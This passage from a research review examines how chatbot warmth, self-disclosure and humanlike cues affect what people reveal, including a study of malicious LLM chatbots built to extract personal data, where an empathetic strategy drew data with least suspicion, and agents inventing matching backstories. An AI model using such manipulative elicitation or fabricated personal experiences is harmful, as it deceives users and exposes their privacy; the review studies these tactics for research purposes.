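Völkel and colleagues suggest that people took the formal chatbot more seriously and so put more effort into their answers. They also suggest that the extraverted chatbot's long messages left people with less energy to write. The wording of the questions may have mattered too, because "What transpired?" sounds like a request for a full account. In the flossing study, formal wording made answers more specific but not longer. In Völkel and colleagues' study, the answers were longer, but we don't know whether they were more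 specific or more personal.

The yes-or-no answers may be a better sign of openness, because someone who wants to keep an argument private can just say there wasn't one. Participants reported an average of 1.61 stressful events to the extraverted chatbot, 1.64 to the average one and 1.61 to the introverted one. Völkel and colleagues used these figures to check that the word counts were comparable, but they also suggest that none of the three personalities made people more willing to admit that something had happened. The test is rough, since some people will have had calmer days while using one chatbot than while using another.

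Participants also did not see the introverted chatbot as introverted. They rated it about as extraverted as the average chatbot and slightly more extraverted than the average person, who scores 3.23 on the same scale. They described it as formal and professional, but also as kind, understanding and sympathetic, which is close to a serious style without coldness. If its manner did encourage people to write more, this combination of formality and kindness may be the reason.

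People may also have written more to the introverted chatbot than to the average one because they felt they were talking to somebody. The introverted chatbot introduced itself as interested in psychology and books, while some participants found the average one "robotic" or "clinical".

Other studies of introverted chatbots do not settle the question. Völkel and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruane and colleagues in which people preferred an extraverted, agreeable chatbot but spent longer with an introverted, less agreeable one. Like length, time is an ambiguous measure of disclosure, since people may need longer to read an unfamiliar style. In contrast, *From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on human-AI interaction, reports that people disclosed less to a counselling chatbot when it had a visual cue, especially when its personality was introverted.

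### What happens over several weeks?

Brief experiments may miss the main benefit of warmth. If people open up a little, get a caring reply and then open up further, the difference in disclosure between a warm agent and a serious one should grow over time.

The best evidence comes from a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and analysed the results for 981 of them. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked.

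The two voice versions differed only in their instructions, which *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces. The engaging voice was to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions. The neutral voice was to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and restrain its emotions, whatever the user's emotional state.

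Fang and colleagues measured disclosure, but only in an exploratory analysis. A language model graded how much information, thought and feeling the user disclosed in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 3 (high). For example, "I'm a nurse" is information, "I think the new rota is unfair" is a thought, and "I dread going in" is a feeling.

People disclosed more information and more thoughts to the engaging voice than to the neutral one, but similar amounts of feeling to both. They used emotional words at least as often with the neutral voice as with the engaging one.

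The topics of conversation may explain this pattern. Conversations with the engaging voice included more small talk, which brings out facts and opinions about a person's life. People asked the neutral voice for advice more often, and someone who wants advice about a family quarrel has to describe it, however the agent sounds, and may well sound upset.

Users may also have disclosed more to the engaging voice because they talked to it for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 5.6. That gave them 11% more time in which to disclose things, even if they were no more open at any given moment. A company that stores the transcripts would collect more information in either case, but a psychologist would want to know whether the voice made users more open or only kept them talking.

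The neutral voice was also cooler than a serious agent has to be. Fang and colleagues classified 28.5% of its messages as empathetic, compared with 42.7% for the engaging voice, and found that it failed to offer support more often. Albert, by contrast, reassured applicants. The trial therefore compared a warm voice with one designed to be distant, and a reserved voice that showed some concern might have done better.

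People disclosed the most to the text chatbot, which used ChatGPT's default style and was the most empathetic of the three versions in this trial, at 47.4% of messages. Disclosure rose with empathy across the three versions, but this does not show that empathy caused the disclosure. A chatbot has more reason to express sympathy when someone has told it something sad. People can also type in places where they would not want to speak aloud, such as a train or a shared office.

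The trial's published scores average each person's conversations over all four weeks, so they don't show whether people gradually disclosed more to the engaging voice. Also, fewer than 40% of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the final sample. If people who disliked the neutral voice were more likely to leave, those who stayed would be unusually comfortable with it, which could hide part of the engaging voice's advantage.

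Other long trials provide even less evidence about disclosure. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 183 people for 21 days, but it compared a companion chatbot with word games, so it can't show how a warmer or cooler chatbot would have affected disclosure.

The UK AI Security Institute varied warmth more finely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The researchers used steering vectors to make a model more or less relationship-seeking, meaning inclined to form a bond with the user. A steering vector is a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Researchers can strengthen or weaken the trait by adding more or less of the pattern, without rewriting the model's instructions.

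People who used the relationship-seeking versions became about 6 percentage points more interested in having an AI companion in future. The effect was strongest for versions that were moderately rather than extremely relationship-seeking. These figures measure attachment, which doesn't necessarily lead to disclosure.

Still, the curve shows why experiments that compare only two agents can mislead. If disclosure also peaks at a moderate level of warmth, agents with warmth levels of 2, 5 and 9 out of 10 might get disclosure scores of 3, 5 and 4. An experiment with the first two agents would find that warmth increases disclosure, while one with the last two would find that it reduces disclosure. Both findings would be correct for the agents tested, and Kaya may have been warmer than the level at which disclosure peaks.

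### How do the results compare?

The evidence for warmth is strongest in experiments that measure feelings. For disclosure, the four-week trial deserves the most weight among the newer experiments. If its participants were divided evenly, it had a better than 90% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.27 between the two voices. Participants disclosed more facts and thoughts to the engaging voice, which seems to contradict the job-interview experiment.

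Both results could be correct, because they concern different kinds of disclosure. ChatGPT users could chat about their day without worrying about what an employer would think, and friendliness may have kept them talking. The job applicants took a risk by disclosing, and a longer, more pleasant chat would not reduce that risk.

The content of a question may matter more than how the agent asks it. Telari and colleagues increased disclosure by asking deeper questions, which fits the pattern in the life-insurance study. A designer who wants users to disclose missed medication should probably improve the question about it before adding emojis.

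More direct evidence may come from a German project due to finish in December 2026. IWM's *Self-disclosure in LLM-based chatbot conversations* describes the project, which compares a formal, expert-like chatbot with a supportive, partner-like one. It will examine people's messages as well as their questionnaire answers, in both emotional and more intellectual conversations.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Result |
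|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Warm or serious interviewer | What applicants let a hiring manager see | Slightly more with the serious agent |
| Cox, flossing study | Casual or formal wording | How specific the answers were | More specific with formal wording |
| Telari and colleagues, both experiments | Relational or factual style | Closeness | Higher with the relational style |
| Telari and colleagues, second experiment | Deep or shallow questions | Disclosure | More with deep questions |
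| *Digital Confessions* | Human or chatbot | Self-rated intimacy of disclosure | No difference |
| *Digital Confessions* | High or low empathy | Self-rated intimacy of disclosure | No direct effect reported |
| Völkel and colleagues | Extraverted, average or introverted chatbot | Words per stressful event | More with the introverted chatbot than the average one |
| Folk and colleagues | More or less supportive replies | Feelings after the conversation, including social connection | Better with supportive replies |
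| Fang and colleagues | Engaging or neutral voice | Disclosure, graded by a language model | More facts and thoughts with the engaging voice, similar feelings |
| *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | How relationship-seeking the model was | Interest in a future AI companion | Highest with moderately relationship-seeking versions |

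## Does it matter whether the agent talks about itself or seems human?

Both can matter, but neither reliably makes people disclose more. An agent's remarks about itself seem to work best when they relate to the user's own problem. Seeming human may encourage people to talk about everyday matters but discourage them from admitting embarrassing ones.

Warm agents often talk about themselves and seem human, as Kaya did with first-person remarks about films and role models. But an agent can be warm without doing either, and a stern agent can do both, for example by mentioning that it once failed an exam.

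### Do people return a chatbot's confidences?

People tend to answer a personal disclosure with a similarly personal one, which psychologists call reciprocity. If a colleague admits to dreading the office party, replying "I see" feels rude, so most people offer something in return. The colleague's remark also shows how personal the conversation can get.

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that reciprocity and the sequence of the exchange both affect whether people reveal intimate information to a computer. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a chatbot that talks about itself usually does so before it asks anything difficult. This gives its users a gentler start as well as something to reciprocate.

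*Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes a longer experiment that shows the problem. Lee and three colleagues first published it in 2020 as *I Hear You, I Feel You*. For three weeks, 47 university students in Japan chatted with a chatbot for seven to ten minutes a day. They all answered its prompts to write about their day. Every other day they also answered two sensitive questions, such as whether anyone had ever abused them or how they would prefer to die. In both parts, the chatbot used the same wording for everyone and revealed nothing about itself.

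The groups differed in the small talk they had between the journal and the sensitive questions. One group had none. In the second, the chatbot made fairly general remarks about itself, and in the third, it covered the same topics but described deeper thoughts and feelings.

Both small-talk groups disclosed more feelings in their answers to the sensitive questions than the group without small talk did. Students who had read the chatbot's deeper remarks wrote the longest answers, but they did not disclose significantly more feelings than those who had read the general ones. The three groups disclosed similar amounts of factual information.

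Lee concludes that deep disclosure by the chatbot encouraged deep disclosure by the students. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the group without small talk missed both the chatbot's remarks and the gradual approach to the sensitive questions. The only fair comparison is between the two small-talk groups, and they differed most clearly in the length of their answers, which is a poor measure of intimacy. The analysis also accounted for differences between questions but apparently not between students, so a few talkative students in one group could have made the difference in length look more certain than it was.

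Still, some students described something like reciprocity. One who had read the deeper remarks felt it was "my responsibility to answer its questions seriously". A student in the group without small talk said that using the chatbot "was like answering a survey every day".

The groups disclosed similar amounts of thought and feeling in the first week and differed only in the second, so an experiment with a single conversation could have missed the effect.

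### Facts, opinions and feelings

In *Dialoging Resonance*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested reciprocity with many more people but much shorter conversations. They recruited 372 film lovers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person talked with a chatbot about films and about life during the COVID-19 pandemic. The chatbot ended each conversation with a recommendation, such as a film to watch or a walk to relieve stress.

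The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions. The factual version shared only facts about itself, such as "I remember watching Titanic". The cognitive version added opinions, for example that online shopping was a great idea because it was safer. The emotional version added feelings, such as how relaxing a good film was after a long day's work. The adaptive version began with facts and moved on to opinions or feelings only after the user did.

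To measure disclosure, Liang and colleagues trained a program to label each reply as containing no disclosure, a fact, an opinion or an emotion. People gave more opinions and feelings after the chatbot had done the same, and they also wrote more:

| The chatbot had just disclosed | Words per reply about films | Words per reply about COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| An opinion | 8.5 | 11.5 |
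| An emotion | 8.9 | 12.4 |

The difference between opinions and emotions was not significant. An opinion such as "I found the ending too sentimental" may therefore lengthen a user's reply nearly as much as a stated emotion, and a serious agent could easily say it.

The chatbot's level of self-disclosure was only weakly linked to the level of people's replies. From the published figures, the strength of this link was between 0.08 and 0.13 out of 1, roughly half as strong as the link between formality and useful answers in the flossing study. People usually stayed a level or two below the chatbot, so it might share a feeling and get a fact in return. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that a chatbot should disclose at a higher level than is expected of the user, instead of matching the user.

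This analysis can't show whether that advice is right, because the researchers left out the adaptive version. That version copied the user's level of disclosure, which would have made it hard to tell who was reciprocating.

The measure of emotional disclosure was also broad, counting exclamation marks, emojis and words such as "wow". "Titanic, wow!" could therefore score higher than "I saw it with my father the week before he died", which contains only facts. If the emotional chatbot wrote more excitedly, people may have copied its punctuation without revealing anything more.

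The statistical tests also make the result look firmer than it is. Each test treated about 1,200 to 1,900 replies as independent, although each person had written several. The tests also grouped replies by what the chatbot had just said, so they compared different points in the conversation as well as different people.

The evidence about how people felt is clearer. People found the emotional version warmer than the factual one, and it made them more inclined to accept the recommendation. An agent that expresses emotion may therefore be more useful for selling a product than for getting a fuller medical history.

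### Why did an emotional chatbot do worse in Delft?

*Designing Mental Health Chatbots* (Shan, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports a less encouraging result. Ninety-four people imagined being a student about to be expelled for earning too few credits. A chatbot then asked about their fears, feelings, thoughts, habits and relationships.

One version said nothing about itself. The second gave facts, such as that academic stress is common among students. The third claimed to have had similar experiences, with lines such as "I've had thoughts that I was afraid to share too."

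After each question, participants rated how much they would be willing to disclose, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.97 with the version that said nothing about itself, 3.27 with the factual one and 3.12 with the emotional one. These differences were not significant, but with about 31 people per version, the study was likely to detect only large ones.

The emotional chatbot did worse on a broader measure. Before and after the conversation, Shan asked people how willing they were to share mental health information. Their willingness rose by 0.32 points with the version that said nothing about itself and by 0.20 with the factual one, but fell by 0.29 with the emotional one (*p* = 0.013 for the overall difference).

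However, the first survey asked about sharing information with "a chatbot", while the second asked about "this chatbot". People may have found the emotional chatbot less appealing than the one they had imagined, without becoming more private in general.

The three experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Lee | Liang and colleagues | Shan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three weeks | Two conversations in about 30 minutes | One short conversation |
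| Subject | Daily life and sensitive questions | Films and the pandemic | An imagined crisis at university |
| What participants did | Wrote about their own lives | Wrote about their own lives | Rated their willingness to disclose |
| When the chatbot talked about itself | Before the sensitive questions | During small talk | In response to the user's troubles |

The last difference may matter most, because someone who has just described a crisis may want attention, and a chatbot that replies "That really resonates with me" turns the conversation to itself. Lee's chatbot told its own stories first and then mostly listened.

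The claims made by Lee's chatbot were also easier to accept, because the students knew from the start that it drew on a human counsellor's background and experience. Its stories could plausibly have been a real person's. Shan's chatbot had no such basis for claiming to have felt lonely. A false claim to have suffered may seem insulting, though few people mind a chatbot falsely claiming to enjoy films.

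The participants in Delft also couldn't disclose anything about themselves in return. They typed no answers, and the program displayed a prepared reply for them based on each rating. People reciprocate partly because they feel they owe the other party something, and it is hard to feel that on behalf of an imaginary student. The thesis is therefore better evidence that people can dislike emotional remarks than that such remarks make them disclose less.

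### Does it help if the story fits the user's problem?

Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, tested whether relevance matters. They had people discuss their work worries with an agent running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and analysed the results for 170 of them.

The agent first asked each person about their main concern. For one group, the system then invented five characters who had faced something similar, and each person chose one to talk to. A computer science student worried about finding work might get a 26-year-old graduate who had struggled to break into AI research. A second group talked to an agent that could make brief, generic remarks such as "I've felt that too", and a third group's agent had no invented character and made no such remarks.

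Another language model rated how much each message disclosed. The figures below show how often users made a deep disclosure straight after each kind of message from the agent:

| Agent | After a deep disclosure by the agent | After any other message |
|---|---|---|
| Matched character | 62.0% | 24.9% |
| Generic remarks | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Neither | – | 37.7% |

People reciprocated only with the matched character. Generic remarks did not change what people said next. This may help explain the weak results in Delft, where the emotional chatbot's remarks were similarly vague.

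These figures don't show that people disclosed more to the matched character overall. When its message wasn't a deep disclosure, people made deep disclosures less often than they did with either of the other agents. More than about a third of the character's messages would have to be deep disclosures for its group to have disclosed more than the group whose agent never talked about itself. The share would have to be roughly half for its group to have disclosed more than the group that got generic remarks.

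The agent may also have told its most personal stories when the conversation had already become personal and users might have opened up anyway. Oh and colleagues also caution that only this group chose whom to talk to. People may feel closer to a character they picked themselves.

The matched character built more rapport than either alternative, especially on ratings of personal relevance. But an agent that invents a career crisis to match the user's deceives more elaborately than one that claims to like comedies. A designer could keep some of the relevance without the deception by having the agent describe, with permission, what real people in the same situation have said. None of these experiments tested that.

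### What changes when people think no human is listening?

An agent can seem human because of its name, its face, how it talks, or who people believe controls it. Researchers at the University of Southern California tested the effect of that belief.

In a 2014 experiment led by the social psychologist Gale Lucas, people had a simulated medical intake interview with a virtual human, an animated character on a screen. Hatmaker reports in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* that 239 adults took part. The researchers told some that a computer controlled the character and others that a person did.

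Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that people who thought they were talking only to a computer disclosed more and were less afraid to do so. Lucas and colleagues attribute this to "the sense that no one is observing or judging".

*It's Only a Computer*, a companion paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, separates the effects of who people thought controlled the character from the effects of who actually did. A human operated the character for some participants and software did for others, regardless of what the researchers had told them. Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less resistance to disclosing and less impression management. Who actually controlled the character affected only how usable participants found the system.

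This is good evidence that the belief itself matters, since the researchers varied it independently of how well the character performed. But participants who thought a person was operating the character also thought this person was hearing about their symptoms at that moment. A chatbot with a human name and a friendly face doesn't necessarily create the same worry if people know it is software.

Some people also seem to care more about an immediate reaction than about who might read their words later. In Lee's interviews, several students said they felt comfortable disclosing even though they knew the researchers might read their answers. One said, "I'm facing only the chatbot when giving my answers, and feel safe doing so." Others said they would hold back even with an anonymous stranger online, because they would have to think about how that person felt.

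Job applicants may worry more about who will read their answers later. Talking to software spares them the embarrassment of watching an interviewer's face, but the manager's decision is just as threatening.

### Do a human name and manner help?

*How Personification and Interactivity Influence Stress-Related Disclosures to Conversational Agents* (Sannon, Stoll and colleagues, 2018) compared a plain survey, an interactive chatbot and an interactive chatbot with human characteristics. Each of the 441 participants used one of these to describe a recent stressful experience.

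People told the humanlike chatbot about fewer problems at home but more problems with money, and more long-lasting problems overall. It was also twice as likely as the other two to get an answer with very little detail.

Later researchers have cited this as evidence that people hide sensitive matters from humanlike chatbots. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, write that people were less likely to share information such as financial or health stress with a humanlike chatbot. Sannon and colleagues' own summary contradicts this on finance, so their study is poor evidence for a simple rule that people hide sensitive matters from such chatbots. The choice of topic alone doesn't show whether people chose a money problem because it felt less intimate than a quarrel at home or because they were more willing to admit it.

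The sparse answers are more worrying for anyone who wants useful information, but chatbots don't always get sparse answers. In a field study with about 600 video game players, Xiao and colleagues found that a chatbot got more informative and specific answers than an ordinary online survey. The chatbot could ask follow-up questions when an answer was vague, which may matter more than whether it seems human.

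Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, had 22 people talk to the same chatbot twice. They introduced it as "Chatbot D12" in one conversation and as "Sam", a human research assistant, in the other, and changed little else. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that people wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting.

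Most of them suspected that Sam was also a chatbot. So even when people don't believe an agent is human, a human name and job title may prompt them to follow the habits of ordinary conversation, in which a one-line answer seems rude.

But the result doesn't clearly favour a humanlike agent. People rated D12 as slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it, and they trusted the two about equally. The sample was tiny, and since everyone talked to both versions, some people may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The questions covered health, work, social life and personal goals but avoided very sensitive topics, so people had little reason to fear Sam's judgement.

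A chatbot's wording may matter separately from its name. *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* varied a chatbot's appearance and conversational style independently, and found that people were more inclined to disclose information when the style was human rather than mechanical. This is only a tendency to disclose, though, and a human style can be serious and not especially warm, as in "Thanks, that's clear. When did the pain start?"

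### Do people feel closer to a human or an AI?

Kleinert et al. separated the label from the words more completely. Their 492 participants exchanged written answers with a partner, then rated how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of overlapping circles. The researchers had prepared all the partner's answers in advance. They collected some from students and generated the rest in February 2024 by having PaLM 2, a Google language model, play fictional students.

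When the questions were personal, the averages were as follows. The published figures give the first row directly and imply the second.

| What the researchers told participants | A human wrote the answers | An AI wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| The partner is an AI | About 3.7 | About 3.7 |

People felt closer to the AI than to real students, but this advantage seemed to disappear when they were told it was an AI. The paper's title, which says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", slightly overstates this. People felt less close to partners labelled as AI (*p* = 0.028), but the label did not significantly change the AI's lead over the students (*p* = 0.155), so the AI may keep some of its advantage when labelled as AI.

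The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships than the students' answers. Participants who thought they were talking to a human also used slightly more of these words when the AI had written their partner's answers (*p* = 0.049). This looks like reciprocity. Sympathetic replies can't explain it, because the partner's prepared answers didn't respond to anything the participant had written.

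Labeling the partner as an AI did not change the proportion of self-disclosing words. But participants who thought they were talking to an AI wrote about 8% less, averaging 182 words instead of 198, so they disclosed a little less in total. Kleinert et al. suggest that people are less motivated to talk to an AI.

### Fear of judgement or a wish for connection?

These results suggest that people may disclose more to a machine because they don't fear being judged, or more to a human because they want to connect with somebody.

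In *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, a short paper on conversational user interfaces, Cox (2025) starts from the idea that disclosure is hard partly because of how we expect others to react. Cox suggests that an agent could encourage disclosure by expressing uncertainty or showing its reasoning, so that users can see how it understands them. This could also backfire, because a patient who has just admitted to drinking every day may not want to read the agent's thoughts about it.

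The two explanations make different predictions about a warm design:

| Change to the agent | If fear of judgement matters most | If connection matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Add a human name and face | People hide more embarrassing facts | People disclose more |
| Add personal stories | Little benefit, or harm if it seems more like a person | People disclose more in return |
| Remind people that it is software | People admit more | People make less effort |

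Kind wording could increase disclosure under either explanation, since it makes harsh judgement seem less likely and the conversation more companionable. So if people disclose more to a warm agent, we still can't tell which explanation is right. A better test would keep the wording equally kind and change only how human the agent seems.

The evidence for fear of judgement comes mainly from medical interviews, where people had something embarrassing to admit. The evidence for connection comes mostly from studies that asked ordinary questions and measured things such as word count and closeness. Both explanations could be right, with fear mattering more as the subject becomes more shameful. That would fit *Digital Confessions*, where the two reactions may have cancelled each other out.

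However, none of these studies varied both the sensitivity of the subject and whether the agent seemed human. The medical interviews also differed from the others because a supposed human operator was listening in. A researcher could test whether the effect of seeming human depends on the subject by asking some people about their hobbies and others about their debts, and telling half of each group that they were talking to a person.

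An agent can talk about itself without making users fear judgement again. In Lee's experiment, students compared the chatbot to a counsellor but said they weren't embarrassed, because it wasn't human. Its picture showed a handshake instead of a face, and the students knew it ran automatically. Designers may therefore be able to provide some of the benefits of conversation while letting users feel as safe from judgement as they do with a machine.

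Neither explanation fully accounts for Albert's lead over Kaya. A wish for connection would have favoured Kaya, who offered far more of it. Fear of judgement could favour Albert if Kaya's chattiness made applicants feel that somebody was judging them. But both agents had human names and faces, and the same manager would see the answers. Reciprocity doesn't predict Albert's lead either. It might have led applicants to tell Kaya more in the chat itself, but the confiding score didn't count what they said there.

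## Is what people tell a friendly agent truthful, and do they see the risk?

People seem less likely to give false personal details to a friendly agent than to a pushy one, but they may make their behaviour sound better than it is. Many don't see who else could use what they say, even when they know the agent is software that doesn't care about them.

People can have a long, intimate conversation with an agent without telling the truth or knowing who will read what they say. Researchers therefore have to measure the amount of disclosure, its truth and the user's awareness of the risk separately, but most experiments so far have measured only the amount.

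### Four ways to ask for personal data

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a dishonest operator could collect personal data through conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of four strategies with one of three language models. Participants chatted about whatever they liked, believing the study was about their experience with the chatbot. Afterwards the researchers explained the study's real purpose and let them withdraw their data.

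The ordinary chatbot had no instructions to collect personal details, while the direct one openly asked for them throughout. The help-first chatbot dealt with the user's request before asking, on the theory that people will trade privacy for something useful. The empathetic chatbot also helped first, and added sympathy, validation, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

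A language model then searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal data, from names to credit card numbers. Its results agreed closely with a researcher's coding of 60 conversations.

| Chatbot | Personal data obtained | Users' trust | Share of 40 verified fakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Least, often none | – | 7.5% |
| Direct | Most | Lower than for the ordinary one | 40% |
| Help-first | Most | Lower than for the ordinary one | 42.5% |
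| Empathetic | In between | Similar to the ordinary one | 10% |

The two blunt chatbots, direct and help-first, obtained similar amounts of information. People expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the help-first one. One person wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Hardly anyone objected to the empathetic chatbot, although a few people found its stories inauthentic and one asked why an AI needed to know such things.

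The empathetic chatbot obtained more personal data than the ordinary one, but this may be mostly because it asked more often, rather than because of its empathy. The ordinary chatbot seldom asked for personal data, while the other three asked about equally often. Comparing the empathetic chatbot with the help-first one is fairer, because both helped and then asked, and only the empathetic one added social touches. People disclosed less to the empathetic chatbot than to the help-first one.

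The details people gave most often were their age, hobbies and country, so a high count needn't mean an intimate conversation.

### How much of the data was false?

After the conversation, participants rated how much fake data they had given the chatbot. Users of the empathetic chatbot reported about as little as users of the ordinary one, and less than users of the blunt ones. Some people lied openly. One told the direct chatbot, "My name is Josh (fictitious for safety reasons)."

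Zhan and colleagues checked some of these reports against the records of Prolific, the website that had supplied the participants. Of 70 sampled people who had admitted to faking, 41 had given details that could be checked, and 40 of those people had given false ones. Of 70 sampled people who said they had been truthful, only 20 had given checkable details, and the details from 17 of them matched the records.

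Of the 40 verified fakers, 16 had used the direct chatbot, 17 the help-first one, 4 the empathetic one and 3 the ordinary one. These people had already given the same details to Prolific, so they were probably reacting to the chatbot rather than hiding the details from the researchers.

However, these figures aren't rates of lying. People gave the empathetic chatbot fewer details than they gave the blunt chatbots, so there were fewer chances to catch a false one. The researchers don't report the share of checkable details that were false, which would be a fairer measure. The records also cover only basic facts such as age, gender, country and employment, so the researchers couldn't check whether people told the truth about their health or marriages.

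### Why call the empathetic strategy the most effective?

Zhan and colleagues call the empathetic strategy the most effective even though it didn't collect the most data, because they judge it as an attacker would. An attacker wants true information from people who don't become suspicious. The first part of that goal is a simple product:

true details = details obtained × share that are true

As an invented example, suppose a blunt chatbot obtains 12 details per person, 25% of them false, while an empathetic one obtains 10, 5% of them false. The blunt chatbot then gets 12 × 0.75 = 9 true details and the empathetic one 10 × 0.95 = 9.5. The attacker also doesn't know which three of the blunt chatbot's 12 details are false. The study doesn't show which chatbot actually obtained more true details.

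The second part of the goal is better supported. People saw less privacy risk in the empathetic chatbot than in the blunt ones, and found its questions roughly as relevant and justified as the ordinary chatbot's. An unsuspicious user might also come back and reveal more, but each participant had only one conversation, so the researchers couldn't test this.

The study found equal trust, but each strategy had about 125 users, too few to detect a small difference reliably. People may therefore have trusted the empathetic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one.

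We also can't tell which feature made the empathetic chatbot seem safe. Users may have reciprocated its stories, and its sympathy may have made the questions feel natural. But its assurances of confidentiality could have lowered the perceived risk on their own, even in an otherwise curt message. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give the same assurances to users of a plain chatbot.

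The direct chatbot's failure also doesn't count against a serious manner. Albert asked personal questions in a job interview, where applicants expected them. But one user who wanted advice on changing jobs was annoyed when the help-first chatbot asked for a name and age instead of skills. A reserved agent that asked only relevant questions might have seemed as safe as the empathetic one.

In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied 84 people in China, mostly students. Participants generally didn't notice that a chatbot was steering them towards private information, and they often found it friendly.

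### Would people have told a form as much?

Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 new participants a web form and promised them a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Only 12 (24%) filled in anything, and four of those gave false information. By comparison, 39 of 40 people (98%) disclosed something to a help-first chatbot, and 40 of 43 (93%) did so to an empathetic one.

People also told the chatbots richer stories than they wrote on the form. Someone who wanted honeymoon advice told a chatbot about meeting their partner at 16 and their mother's opposition to the marriage. Answers to the form's open question included "I like country music".

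This comparison favors the chatbots. The researchers recruited the form group separately and compared it with only two of the 12 chatbots, chosen because they were the most successful at getting people to disclose. The form was also labeled "entirely optional" and had a button for continuing without it. A chatbot's question has no such button and can feel rude to ignore.

Warmth can't explain the gap either, since at least as many people disclosed personal data to the help-first chatbot as to the empathetic one. A company that replaces a form with a chatbot should therefore expect to collect more personal data, even if the chatbot has no personality.

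### Can a better conversation make answers less honest?

People lie to protect their privacy, but they also lie to look good, and a pleasant conversation may make that more tempting. In the job interviews, interviewees engaged in about as much impression management with Kaya as with Albert, but an experiment on drinking suggests that a chattier agent can lead people to describe themselves more flatteringly.

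Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, analysed answers from 165 students at a US university. Some students spoke to a human interviewer, some filled in an online survey and the rest used a scripted chatbot. One version of the chatbot responded to what students said during the opening small talk. If a student mentioned swimming, it replied "Water sports are fun" and asked how often they went. The other version gave everyone the same generic follow-up. Both then asked the same questions about alcohol, diet and exercise.

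| Average answer | Generic chatbot | Responsive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic drinks in a typical week | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Times drunk in the past 30 days | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Servings of fruit and vegetables yesterday | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Days with exercise in the past week | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Only the difference in how often students got drunk was significant, with a *d* of about 0.4. Schuetzler and colleagues used a one-sided test, which gave *p* = 0.019. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.04.

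The researchers didn't know how much anybody really drank. But they assigned students at random, so the most likely explanation is that those who used the responsive chatbot understated their drinking. Students could instead have exaggerated to the generic chatbot, since some like to boast about drinking. This is less likely because students reported even less drinking to the human interviewer, a 34-year-old man in professional clothes, than to the chatbots, as we would expect if they were embarrassed.

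This result and the finding that the empathetic chatbot drew little false data can both be true. Friendliness could plausibly reduce lies told out of distrust, such as giving a false name, and increase lies told to make a good impression, such as reporting only half of what one drinks.

Software may still get more honest answers than human interviewers do. In *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, an experiment with more than 600 people, participants reported more socially undesirable behaviour to automated interviewers than to human ones. The clearest differences included how often they drank and attended religious services. But the research as a whole is mixed. *Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment* reports that some earlier studies found chatbots reduced answers that made respondents look good, compared with human interviewers, while others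 found an increase or no difference.

Lies about drinking matter more to a clinic than lies about a patient's name or age, which a nurse can usually check against a record. Only the patient knows how many drinks they had last week.

### Why confide in something that doesn't care?

People can confide in an agent without believing it has feelings. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had experienced a chatbot as empathetic. Their descriptions of empathy covered five components, and most participants thought chatbots lacked two of them.

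| Component | Meaning | Present in chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasping someone's thoughts, situation or emotions | Yes |
| Resonating | Feeling an emotion that matches theirs | No |
| Caring | Being genuinely concerned about them | No |
| Expressing | Showing support through words and tone | Yes |
| Helping | Giving useful advice or challenging their views | Yes |

Almost all the participants regarded a chatbot's empathy as simulated, but almost all said they shared more when they perceived it. One had talked to a chatbot about losing her father. She valued that it recalled what she had said in earlier conversations and told her that her feelings made sense, and she didn't need it to grieve with her.

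Some people found it easier to disclose things to a chatbot because it had no real feelings, which gave them no reason to be embarrassed. Others became less open when a chatbot seemed fake. A few participants felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathized with their irritation instead of addressing the error.

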